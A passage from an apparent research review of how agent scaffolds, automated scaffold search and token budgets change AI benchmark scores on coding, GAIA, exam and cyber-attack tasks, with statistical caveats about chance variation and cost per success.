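| Subagents | None | Hermes: three at a time by default |
| Checking | Left to the model | Hermes: can refuse to let the agent stop |
| Limits | Steps, cost, time and malformed replies in a row | Gemini CLI: 100 turns, plus loop detection |

Even the smallest scaffold has a loop, a way to act, a record of what has happened and a rule for stopping. With only a shell tool, the model can search, edit files and run tests. Mini-SWE-agent's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of much larger scaffolds, although the scores come from different models. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that most of the extra code in commercial products serves other purposes, such as security and the user interface.

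However, even the minimal design has grown. Its developers recently added the time limit and the cap on malformed replies. The cap stops an agent that keeps making the same formatting mistake.

### Improving a scaffold automatically

Engineers usually improve a scaffold by reading records of failed runs, guessing at the cause, changing the code and trying again. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, handed this work to a coding agent, which they call the proposer. They kept the model fixed and searched for the scaffold *H* with the highest expected score,

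*H*\* = argmax over *H* of E[*r*(τ, *x*)],

where *x* is a task, τ is the trace, or full record, of the model's run at it in scaffold *H*, and *r* is the score. The search goes as follows.

1. Run a few existing scaffolds on a set of practice tasks, and save their code, scores and traces in a folder.
2. Have the proposer look through the folder for the causes of failures and write one or more new scaffolds.
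3. Discard any new scaffold that doesn't meet the basic technical requirements. Run the others on the practice tasks and save their results in the folder too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Take the best scaffold, or several if accuracy has to be weighed against cost, and score it on tasks that played no part in the search.

A typical search tried about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and took a few hours. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, proposed the scaffolds and read a median of 82 files per round in the most demanding setting.

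Reading the full traces helped the proposer a lot. In an experiment on classifying texts, the best scaffold reached 56.7% on the practice tasks when the proposer could read them, and 41.3% when it had only code and scores. Adding summaries written by a model didn't help (38.7%), apparently because they dropped the details that explained the failures, which can also happen in compaction.

One search shows how the proposer used this record. Its early candidates combined structural changes to the program with a rewritten prompt, and the scores fell. In its notes, the proposer attributed the drop to the prompt, so it tested the structural changes separately. Eventually it left the existing steps unchanged and only added to them, which produced the search's best scaffold.

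*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to improve only the prompts. GEPA splits the tasks into one set for feedback and another for selection. In each round, it runs one candidate on a few feedback tasks. A model then reads the traces, the scores and any comments from the scorer, such as error messages, and rewrites one of the candidate's prompts. If the new version does better on those tasks, GEPA scores it on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool of candidates. Finally, it returns the candidate with the best average score on the selection set.

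Always revising the current best prompt could trap the search in one approach. GEPA therefore keeps prompts that are the best on at least one selection task, and picks each one to revise with a probability proportional to the number of tasks it leads. If one prompt is best on three tasks and another is best on a fourth, the first prompt has a 75% chance of being picked.

One system answers questions by searching twice. Its original prompt only instructed the model to write the second query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version instructs the model to work out what is still missing. For example, if the first search found the population of one parish but the question is about the whole region, the second should look for the region's population.

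Any such search can overfit, because among 60 scaffolds some will score well by luck or because they suit the practice tasks. Step 5 is meant to catch this, but Lee and colleagues skipped it for TerminalBench-2. They searched and reported results on the same 89 command-line tasks, arguing that the benchmark was too small to split. They checked the scaffolds for text copied from particular tasks, but a scaffold can overfit a benchmark without copying from it. *HERO* (2026), which reran Meta-Harness with GPT-5 as the proposer, kept the original scaffold unless a new one beat it on the pool of tasks used for selection. This rule avoids adopting a scaffold that scores worse on that pool, but it can't detect one that scores better only because it suits those tasks.

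*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) removes the separate proposer. The model edits its own scaffold while training also changes its weights, so a higher final score can't be credited to the scaffold alone.

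## How much does the choice of scaffold change a score?

To measure the effect of a scaffold, researchers keep the model and the tasks fixed and change only the scaffold. In most such comparisons from 2026, swapping one well-developed scaffold for another changed a model's score by less than ten percentage points, and often by no more than rerunning the same scaffold did. Some found gaps of more than 20 points. In those cases, one scaffold usually failed at something basic, had different tools, or was run on tasks that strained one part of it.

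### A gap of 28 points

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds using five models. Starace registered the predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on questions requiring web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times in each scaffold.

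The first scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that reviewed progress and could ask for revisions. In the third, the model wrote a full plan without using tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt that included the plan. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffold for each model, in percentage points. Some Claude runs crashed because of a bug, so the Level 2 results appear with and without those runs.

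| Model | Level 1, without crashed runs | Level 2, without crashed runs | Level 2, crashed runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus had the largest gap between scaffolds, scoring 56% on Level 2 in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would vary less between scaffolds. Among the Claude models, this held on Level 1, but on Level 2 the strongest model varied most. The statistical test over both levels rejected the prediction.

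The crashes make the size of the Opus gap uncertain. They occurred when Anthropic's service returned an error code that its software library couldn't read, and they mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two planning scaffolds. Counting every crash as a wrong answer reduces the gap to 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 22. This probably understates the planning scaffolds' performance, since they didn't cause the defect. But the error code came from the tool that fetches web pages, so the crashed runs may include more than their share of difficult searches. Leaving them out may therefore overstate the gap. The ReAct loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds.

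### Scaffolds that performed about equally

In a February 2026 note, METR found that Claude Code and Codex did not clearly outperform the two scaffolds of its own that it mostly uses to test models, a ReAct loop and Triframe, though some readers had suspected they would do much better. METR compared the scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

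The researcher also read runs in which the commercial products did much worse than METR's scaffolds, and corrected cases where the scoring code had rejected a correct answer because of a stray space or line break. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. The products may still have been at a disadvantage, because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

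Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested the common assumption that a company's own scaffold gets the most out of its model. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's scaffold and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, and both also ran in deepagents, which works with models from many companies. The 80 tasks were private or newer than the models' training data, and each model attempted them twice in each scaffold. Claude scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold than in deepagents, with a 95% interval from −10.0 to +7.5. GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's scaffold than in deepagents, with an interval from −4.4 to +6.9. With intervals this wide, the real differences could be several points in either direction.

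In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and the 100-line mini-SWE-agent. They also reran every model in at least one scaffold with nothing changed, a comparison that most studies lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun changed 13% of outcomes from success to failure or the reverse. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

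Liu and Han also ran four of the models on the rest of the benchmark, with 445 scorable tasks, which gave much tighter bounds. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Across all pairs of scaffolds on each model, eight of the twelve intervals excluded a gap of more than 5 points. These results are the strongest evidence that the extra features of a large commercial scaffold add little to the success rate on ordinary programming repairs.

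Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, got similar results on a different benchmark. Two models attempted 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro in three scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Scores differed between scaffolds by at most 2 percentage points with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 8 with MiniMax M2.5. The 8-point difference amounts to only four tasks, and its interval ran from 0 to 18 points.

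### Similar scores at different costs

Scaffolds that solve about the same number of tasks can use very different amounts of text, which affects their cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

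Part of a scaffold's token use comes from the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every call, which take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But a scaffold with short instructions can still use more tokens overall if the model takes more steps in it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Because the model processes the growing record again at every step, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

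Vats and Golev report a far larger difference. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens for each task it solved and Goose used 28,000, a ratio of about 40. That ratio is hard to believe, because Goose's total works out at fewer than 800 tokens per turn, about as many as mini-SWE-agent's instructions alone take up in every call. Vats and Golev relied on each scaffold's own totals, and Goose's may leave out most of the rereading. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted all the tokens sent to and received from the models, and measured 249,000 per task for Goose and 331,000 for OpenCode. Its models and tasks were different, but most of the fortyfold gap probably comes from how the tokens were counted.

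Arjmandi had the same problem. The first version of the paper counted deepagents' cached tokens twice, which made deepagents look much more expensive than it was. After the correction, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's. But 58 of the Claude runs had no usage record, and including their cost could change which of the two scaffolds used with Claude was cheaper.

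### Broken and minimal scaffolds

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested general-purpose scaffolds on 350 real software issues, gives the clearest example of a broken baseline. One of the scaffolds, OpenClaw, was first connected to the benchmark in the simplest possible way, and the model had to write out its changes as text in the exact format the scorer required. GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the issues with this setup. It solved 71.2% when it could edit the files directly and the benchmark's own software extracted the changes. In the simple setup, 69% of the submissions had formatting errors that prevented the scorer from applying them. Nearly all of the 52-point gap therefore comes from the connection to the benchmark and is little evidence of how well OpenClaw helps a model fix software.

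Zheng and colleagues then used the better connection for seven scaffolds and three models, with three runs of each combination, and still found a gap of up to 24.3 points. In *Harness-Bench*, which scores 274 general work tasks with partial credit, the best and worst of seven scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the ten models, but 39.2 points apart for Qwen3.8-27B, a small model. In both studies, one or two scaffolds account for most of the largest gaps.

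| Study and model | Gap across all seven scaffolds | Gap without the two lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen 3.6-flash | 24.3 points | 10.3 points |
| Zheng and colleagues, GLM 5.1 | 10.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Yao and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B | 39.2 points | 6.8 points |

Leaving out the lowest scores always narrows a range, but in Zheng and colleagues' results the same two scaffolds came last each time: GenericAgent, which is designed to be economical, and a version of it that an automatic search had modified. GenericAgent was less successful than Hermes, the best scaffold, but cost between a fifth and two fifths as much to run. Its small size alone doesn't explain its low scores, because mini-SWE-agent is tiny and did as well as Claude Code in Liu and Han's tests.

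The largest gaps involve very small models in scaffolds built for bigger ones. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested their own scaffold against three others on models that can run on a laptop. With a model of about two billion parameters, Mingbird scored 0.82 out of 1 and the best rival scored 0.27. The rivals had at least 90 minutes for each task but stopped within two minutes in 53 of their 54 runs, 31 of which scored zero. Mingbird's advantage here comes largely from keeping the model working, because it checks that the required files exist before it lets the model finish.

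A single rule can also lower a good scaffold's score. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set. When the model's reply reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, while OpenCode ended the run. OpenCode ended 34 runs this way, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit, OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, an improvement just short of statistical significance.

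In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark and found that a scaffold's rules for stopping commands and runs can affect scores. On 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands and 19 in PI, a much simpler scaffold. GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. PI sets no time limit on commands, and across two benchmarks 34 of its runs got stuck waiting for a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands, so it had less need for the scaffold to set them. OpenHands can end runs too early, because it stops a run after several identical failed actions. It stopped 55 runs this way, and only one of them scored above zero. Of the 55, 48 were with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the new text.

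### Different tools

Starace's ReAct loop could operate a web browser, but it lacked the search tool and text editor that the other two scaffolds had. For Opus, almost the whole gap is between ReAct and the other two. Across both levels, excluding crashed runs, the odds of a correct answer were about 3.3 times as high with the rater scaffold as with ReAct, and about 3.6 times as high with the plan-first scaffold. The improvement could come from the search tool, from the planning that both scaffolds include, or from both. The experiment can't separate these causes, so the 28 points can't be attributed to planning and rating alone.

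Comparing the two scaffolds that had the same tools avoids this problem, and it shows that the arrangement of the loop still matters for some models. Haiku scored only 22.6% on the easier questions in the plan-first scaffold, clearly below its results in the other two. Gemini scored higher with the plan-first scaffold, at 86.0% on the harder questions compared with 75.2% with the rater, although the confidence intervals overlap.

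In programming, the exact set of tools seems to matter less, probably because different tools can do the same work. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and, in a separate test, the command line. Each time, Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hardest tasks changed by at most one task.

Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off to limit costs, although the registered plan had called for it to be on. This may have enlarged the gaps, because a model that can't reason at length before acting may depend more on a scaffold that makes it plan. Liu and Han provide at most weak evidence for this, from only 45 tasks. Switching off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode.

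### The kind of task

An average difference near zero can hide larger differences that cancel out. Of Arjmandi's 80 tasks, 61 were repairs to existing projects and 19 were programming contest problems. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's scaffold scored 9.0 points lower than deepagents on the repairs and 23.7 points higher on the contest problems. Averaged over all 80 tasks, the difference was −1.25 points. A gap this large between the two groups would rarely arise if the kind of task didn't matter (*p* = 0.003). However, Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and the interval for the contest estimate runs from 3 to 45 points. GPT-5.5 didn't show this pattern, since it solved every contest problem in both scaffolds.

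Li and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks. Kimi K3 did best in the same scaffold, openJiuwen, on all three, but the best scaffold for each of the other four models varied by benchmark. In some cases the best scaffold led by only one or two points in a single run, which is too little to establish a pattern. Liu and Han's results are more convincing because they repeated their runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 in both OpenCode runs, and 21 and 20 in the two mini-SWE-agent runs. On the larger set of easier tasks, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart.

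A scaffold's effect is easiest to predict when the task uses up a resource that the scaffold manages, such as the context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a context window of only 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of one scaffold. The first kept the whole conversation. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled up, and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. With normal windows there is less to gain. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its window in 11 of 45 runs in mini-SWE-agent, which has no way to shorten the conversation, but the other scaffolds failed most of those tasks too.

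The choice of scaffold may also matter more on tasks with images or other media than on text tasks. Depending on the scaffold, Kimi-K3 scored from 60.0 to 69.5 on *Harness-Bench*'s general tasks, and from 28.1 (in Codex) to 72.7 (in OpenClaw) on 26 multimodal tasks.

### Chance variation between runs

For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. When they repeated the whole benchmark with nothing changed, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that detecting a true 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the benchmark, and a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

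Scores vary more on small benchmarks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 53% and 73% on 15 customer service tasks, depending on the scaffold. One of the 73% setups scored 87% when rerun. The best and worst scaffolds differed by only three tasks, and the two identical runs differed by two.

A difference between scaffolds can be statistically significant in one run but not when runs are combined. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which was significant by the usual test. When the runs were combined, the difference was 1.8 points, which was not significant.

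Chance can also make different scaffolds appear to solve different tasks. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) ran four models in five scaffolds on 413 software issues. With one of the models, two scaffolds solved almost the same number of issues, but each solved dozens that the other missed. Chance could explain some of this difference, because identical reruns in Liu and Han's study changed the outcome of 6% to 13% of tasks, which would be 25 to 54 of these 413 issues. Liu and Han also checked whether tasks that only one scaffold had solved would again be solved only by that scaffold. Of 12 tasks on which a pair of scaffolds disagreed in both runs, the same scaffold succeeded both times on five, and the other scaffold succeeded the second time on seven.

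Chance can therefore explain many of the gaps of a few points, but not the largest ones. Zheng and colleagues averaged three runs of 350 tasks, so a 24-point gap is far outside normal variation. Claude's drop from 36 tasks with OpenHands to 19 with PI comes from a single counted run, but if reruns change the results of about 13% of 63 tasks, chance would rarely produce a net difference of more than six tasks.

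### Whether model rankings survive a change of scaffold

Li and colleagues report that model rankings reverse between scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.9 points in OpenHands but lost to it by 30.2 points in PI. The PI result is solid, but Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks out of 63, which could easily be chance. The data are convincing evidence that the gap between two models can depend on the scaffold, but weaker evidence that their order reverses.

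*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests whether agents' results on a selection of tasks can predict their results on the full benchmark, using eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. For agents whose scaffold had played no part in choosing the tasks, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92, using the best selection method for each benchmark. The scores themselves were harder to predict, with an *R*² of 0.65. Ndzomga ranked complete agents, each a particular model in a particular scaffold. An agent's rank can be predictable even if its model would rank differently in another scaffold, so these results don't show that model rankings are stable across scaffolds, and they don't conflict with Li and colleagues'.

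Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how reliably nine benchmarks rank complete agents and their underlying models. Their reliability score runs from 0, when a ranking is all noise, to 1, when it would come out the same under new conditions. Rankings of complete agents scored from 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark.

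Adding tasks does little to improve the ranking of models. Let σ²_M be the variance that comes from lasting differences between models, σ²_MA the variance that comes from some models suiting some scaffolds better, and *n* the number of scaffolds tested. With unlimited tasks, the reliability approaches

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / *n*).

Suppose σ²_M is 2 and σ²_MA is 1. With one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 0.67 however many tasks the benchmark contains, but the limit rises to 0.86 with three scaffolds. In Hardy and colleagues' data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks, so an evaluator who wants to rank models will often learn more from adding a second scaffold than from adding tasks.

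## How much does a larger compute budget change a score?

With the same model and scaffold, a larger token budget can raise a score by more than ten percentage points or by almost nothing. The gain depends largely on how large the budget already was and on whether the agent can find out that an answer is wrong. Most of the controlled evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published several studies on this in 2026.

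### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

AISI's broadest study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using one plain ReAct scaffold. Two, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, test software work. The others are FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) and HealthBench (medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria). The study also reused AISI's earlier results on two sets of cyberattack tasks, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

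Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens on the five main benchmarks and up to 100 million on the cyber tasks, including text the model reread at each call. The scaffold compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. After submitting an answer, the agent could revise it and submit again, up to 999 times. In half of the attempts, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct and stopped at the first correct one. In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. To prevent endless loops, a second model ended the run once three submissions in a row were equivalent.

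The table shows the average gain in score when the compute budget is larger than published evaluations usually allow. Where those usual budgets vary, McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
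| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on software were small partly because of the token budget they were measured from. For TerminalBench, 7.3 million tokens corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, but the median time limit for its tasks is 15 minutes, so many published runs stop far earlier.

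AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, starts from a smaller budget and reports larger gains. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and raising it from 1 million to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam. These look like relative gains, not percentage points, because a rise of 22 points on Humanity's Last Exam would be nearly twice the 11.9 points that McFadyen and colleagues measured over a much wider range of budgets. Since the models' final scores averaged about 42%, a relative gain of 22% would be seven or eight points. The published table doesn't allow the same check on the software figure, but if it is also relative, the gain is about 13 points.

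### A score as a curve

McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score, so a single set of long runs gave them the score at every smaller budget too. If attempt *i* ends with score *s*ᵢ and first reaches it after κᵢ tokens, the average score of *N* attempts at budget *t* is

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ *t*),

where the last term is 1 if the attempt had reached its score by then and 0 otherwise. Suppose that of five attempts, three succeed, after 0.4, 3 and 8 million tokens. The score is 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens and 60% at 10 million.

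If a model's score is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. All six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens. All ten models tested on capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, were still improving at 50 million.

Scores often rise with the logarithm of the budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds four points, the next four points take another 10 million tokens, and the four after that take another 20 million. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens before any attempt succeeded.

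*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern on two simulated networks, with no plateau up to 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. This is almost certainly a relative gain as well. The attack on the larger network has 32 steps, so a gain of 59 percentage points would be about 19 extra steps. The newest model already averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, so that gain would bring its average to about 29, but no run got beyond 22.

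A likely reason for the logarithm is that tasks differ enormously in how many tokens they need. If a tenth of the tasks need between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, another tenth between 100,000 and 1 million, and so on, then each tenfold increase in the budget adds the same number of solved tasks. AISI found some direct evidence of such a spread by comparing the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take, across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. The number of tokens grew as the human time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. These figures rise faster than the measured exponent implies, so the rule is very rough.

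The straight line can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100% and some tasks may be beyond the model at any budget. *EdgeBench* (2026) therefore fits an S-shaped curve to agents' progress, though it plots progress against the time an agent has spent interacting with its environment rather than the tokens it has used.

### Long tasks and time horizons

A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first because they need more tokens. AISI first estimated that The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, would take a human expert 14 hours, and later raised that to about 20. No model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a failure at 10 million would be weak evidence that a model couldn't finish the attack.

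The cap also lowers time horizons. For an 80% success rate on cyber tasks, AISI estimates the best models' horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the larger budget. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If a horizon doubles every five months, a trend 60% steeper would double it about every three months.

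The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the direction of the change. AISI's slightly earlier *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so the estimate appears to extrapolate beyond the tasks. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and few people had been timed on them. AISI kept the cap of 2.5 million tokens to make results comparable over time. It reported that without a cap, the newest models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon.

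These estimates date from mid-2026, and models have improved since. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had broken into a better-defended network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt.

### Cost per success

A higher success rate may not be worth the extra cost. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The cost per success is high when the budget is very small, because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

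In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave DeepSeek v4 Flash three attempts at each of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. They then checked the records to see which attempts would have succeeded within $0.80.

| | Limit of $0.80 | Limit of $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 117 attempts | 89 | 101 |
| Total cost | $30.43 | $48.88 |
| Cost per success | $0.34 | $0.48 |

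Kassianik and colleagues report costs three times as high, $1.03 and $1.45 per solved challenge, apparently because they divide the cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one round.

The higher limit added 12 successes for $18.45, or $1.54 each, more than four times the average cost at the lower limit. The lower limit therefore gives more solutions for a fixed sum, but an evaluator who used it would miss those 12 successes, which may include the hardest challenges the model can solve. AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending on tests. That budget helps estimate what an attack would cost, but it can be too small to show what the model could do.

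Single runs are still fairly cheap. At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator can also divide a budget among several independent attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that used the whole budget with ten attempts that each used a tenth of it. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded, a measure known as pass@10.

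| Benchmark | One long attempt | Any of ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten short attempts pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

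A short attempt is often enough to answer an exam question, so splitting the budget across ten separate attempts starts to beat one long attempt at a fairly small budget. Software repairs and research mathematics take many steps, and a small budget split ten ways leaves every attempt unfinished. Newer models gained less from separate attempts than older models did. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with one long attempt even at the full budget of 10 million tokens.

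The HealthBench gain is doubtful. Its scores are continuous, so McFadyen and colleagues counted any score above the median as a success. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, was also erratic, and its scores differed from the consensus of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where a perfect answer gets 1. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions. They would in an average, but counting the best of ten attempts favours those the grader overrated. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, since the same grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

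### Being told that an answer is correct

On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the scaffold gave agents feedback on whether they were right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 points without it. The feedback had no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

The feedback seems to work mainly by keeping the agent searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of runs without feedback ended because the agent kept giving the same answer, compared with 46% of runs with it. About half of the runs with feedback ended with a correct answer. An agent that learns its answer is wrong has a reason to drop it and try another approach. Some of the gain may also come from repeated guessing. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent this, but agents still needed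 12 or 13 submissions to get most of the benefit.

Such scores may not carry over to work where nobody can check the answer. That applies even to the runs without feedback, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, and the agent didn't have to identify which one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where agents often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, having another model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

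Scores with feedback are therefore most realistic for tasks with a built-in way to check answers. Someone breaking into a server knows at once whether the attack has worked, and a mathematician can run a formal proof through a proof checker. A doctor who asks for a diagnosis, however, gets one answer and may not learn for weeks whether it was right.

### Budgets that agents leave unspent

Raising the token limit makes no difference to an agent that stops before reaching the old one. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, more than 90% of attempts on four of the five benchmarks ended with the agent repeating answers while it still had tokens left. On the fifth, TerminalBench, about a third of attempts used up the budget.

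A case study from June 2026 tested ways to get agents to use more of their budget. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems that a judge, also a language model, would like. The agent had to infer the judge's preferences from its scores. The budget, which was the number of poems the judge would score, ranged from 100 to 10,000. With larger budgets, agents used more scores but a smaller share of those available. Giving the agent a better prompt and changing its scaffold together roughly doubled the results at every budget.

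The prompt told the agent that near-perfect results were possible and gave general advice on searching. Agents given this prompt learned more from each score without requesting more scores, and at the largest budget they used about 1.3 times as many tokens. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000 scores, telling the agent only that high scores were possible raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412.

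The scaffold change was a handoff, in which each submission ended the agent's run and started a new agent with the best prompt so far, a summary and all the earlier results. Compacting the context every 40,000 tokens also worked well. Two cruder methods did worse. When the scaffold refused to finish until the agent had used 95% of its allotted scores, agents used the remainder to score large batches of poems from prompts they had already tested. When it told them to work harder, agents in 13 of 15 runs replied that they had run out of useful ideas, and on average these runs had more than half of their scores left.

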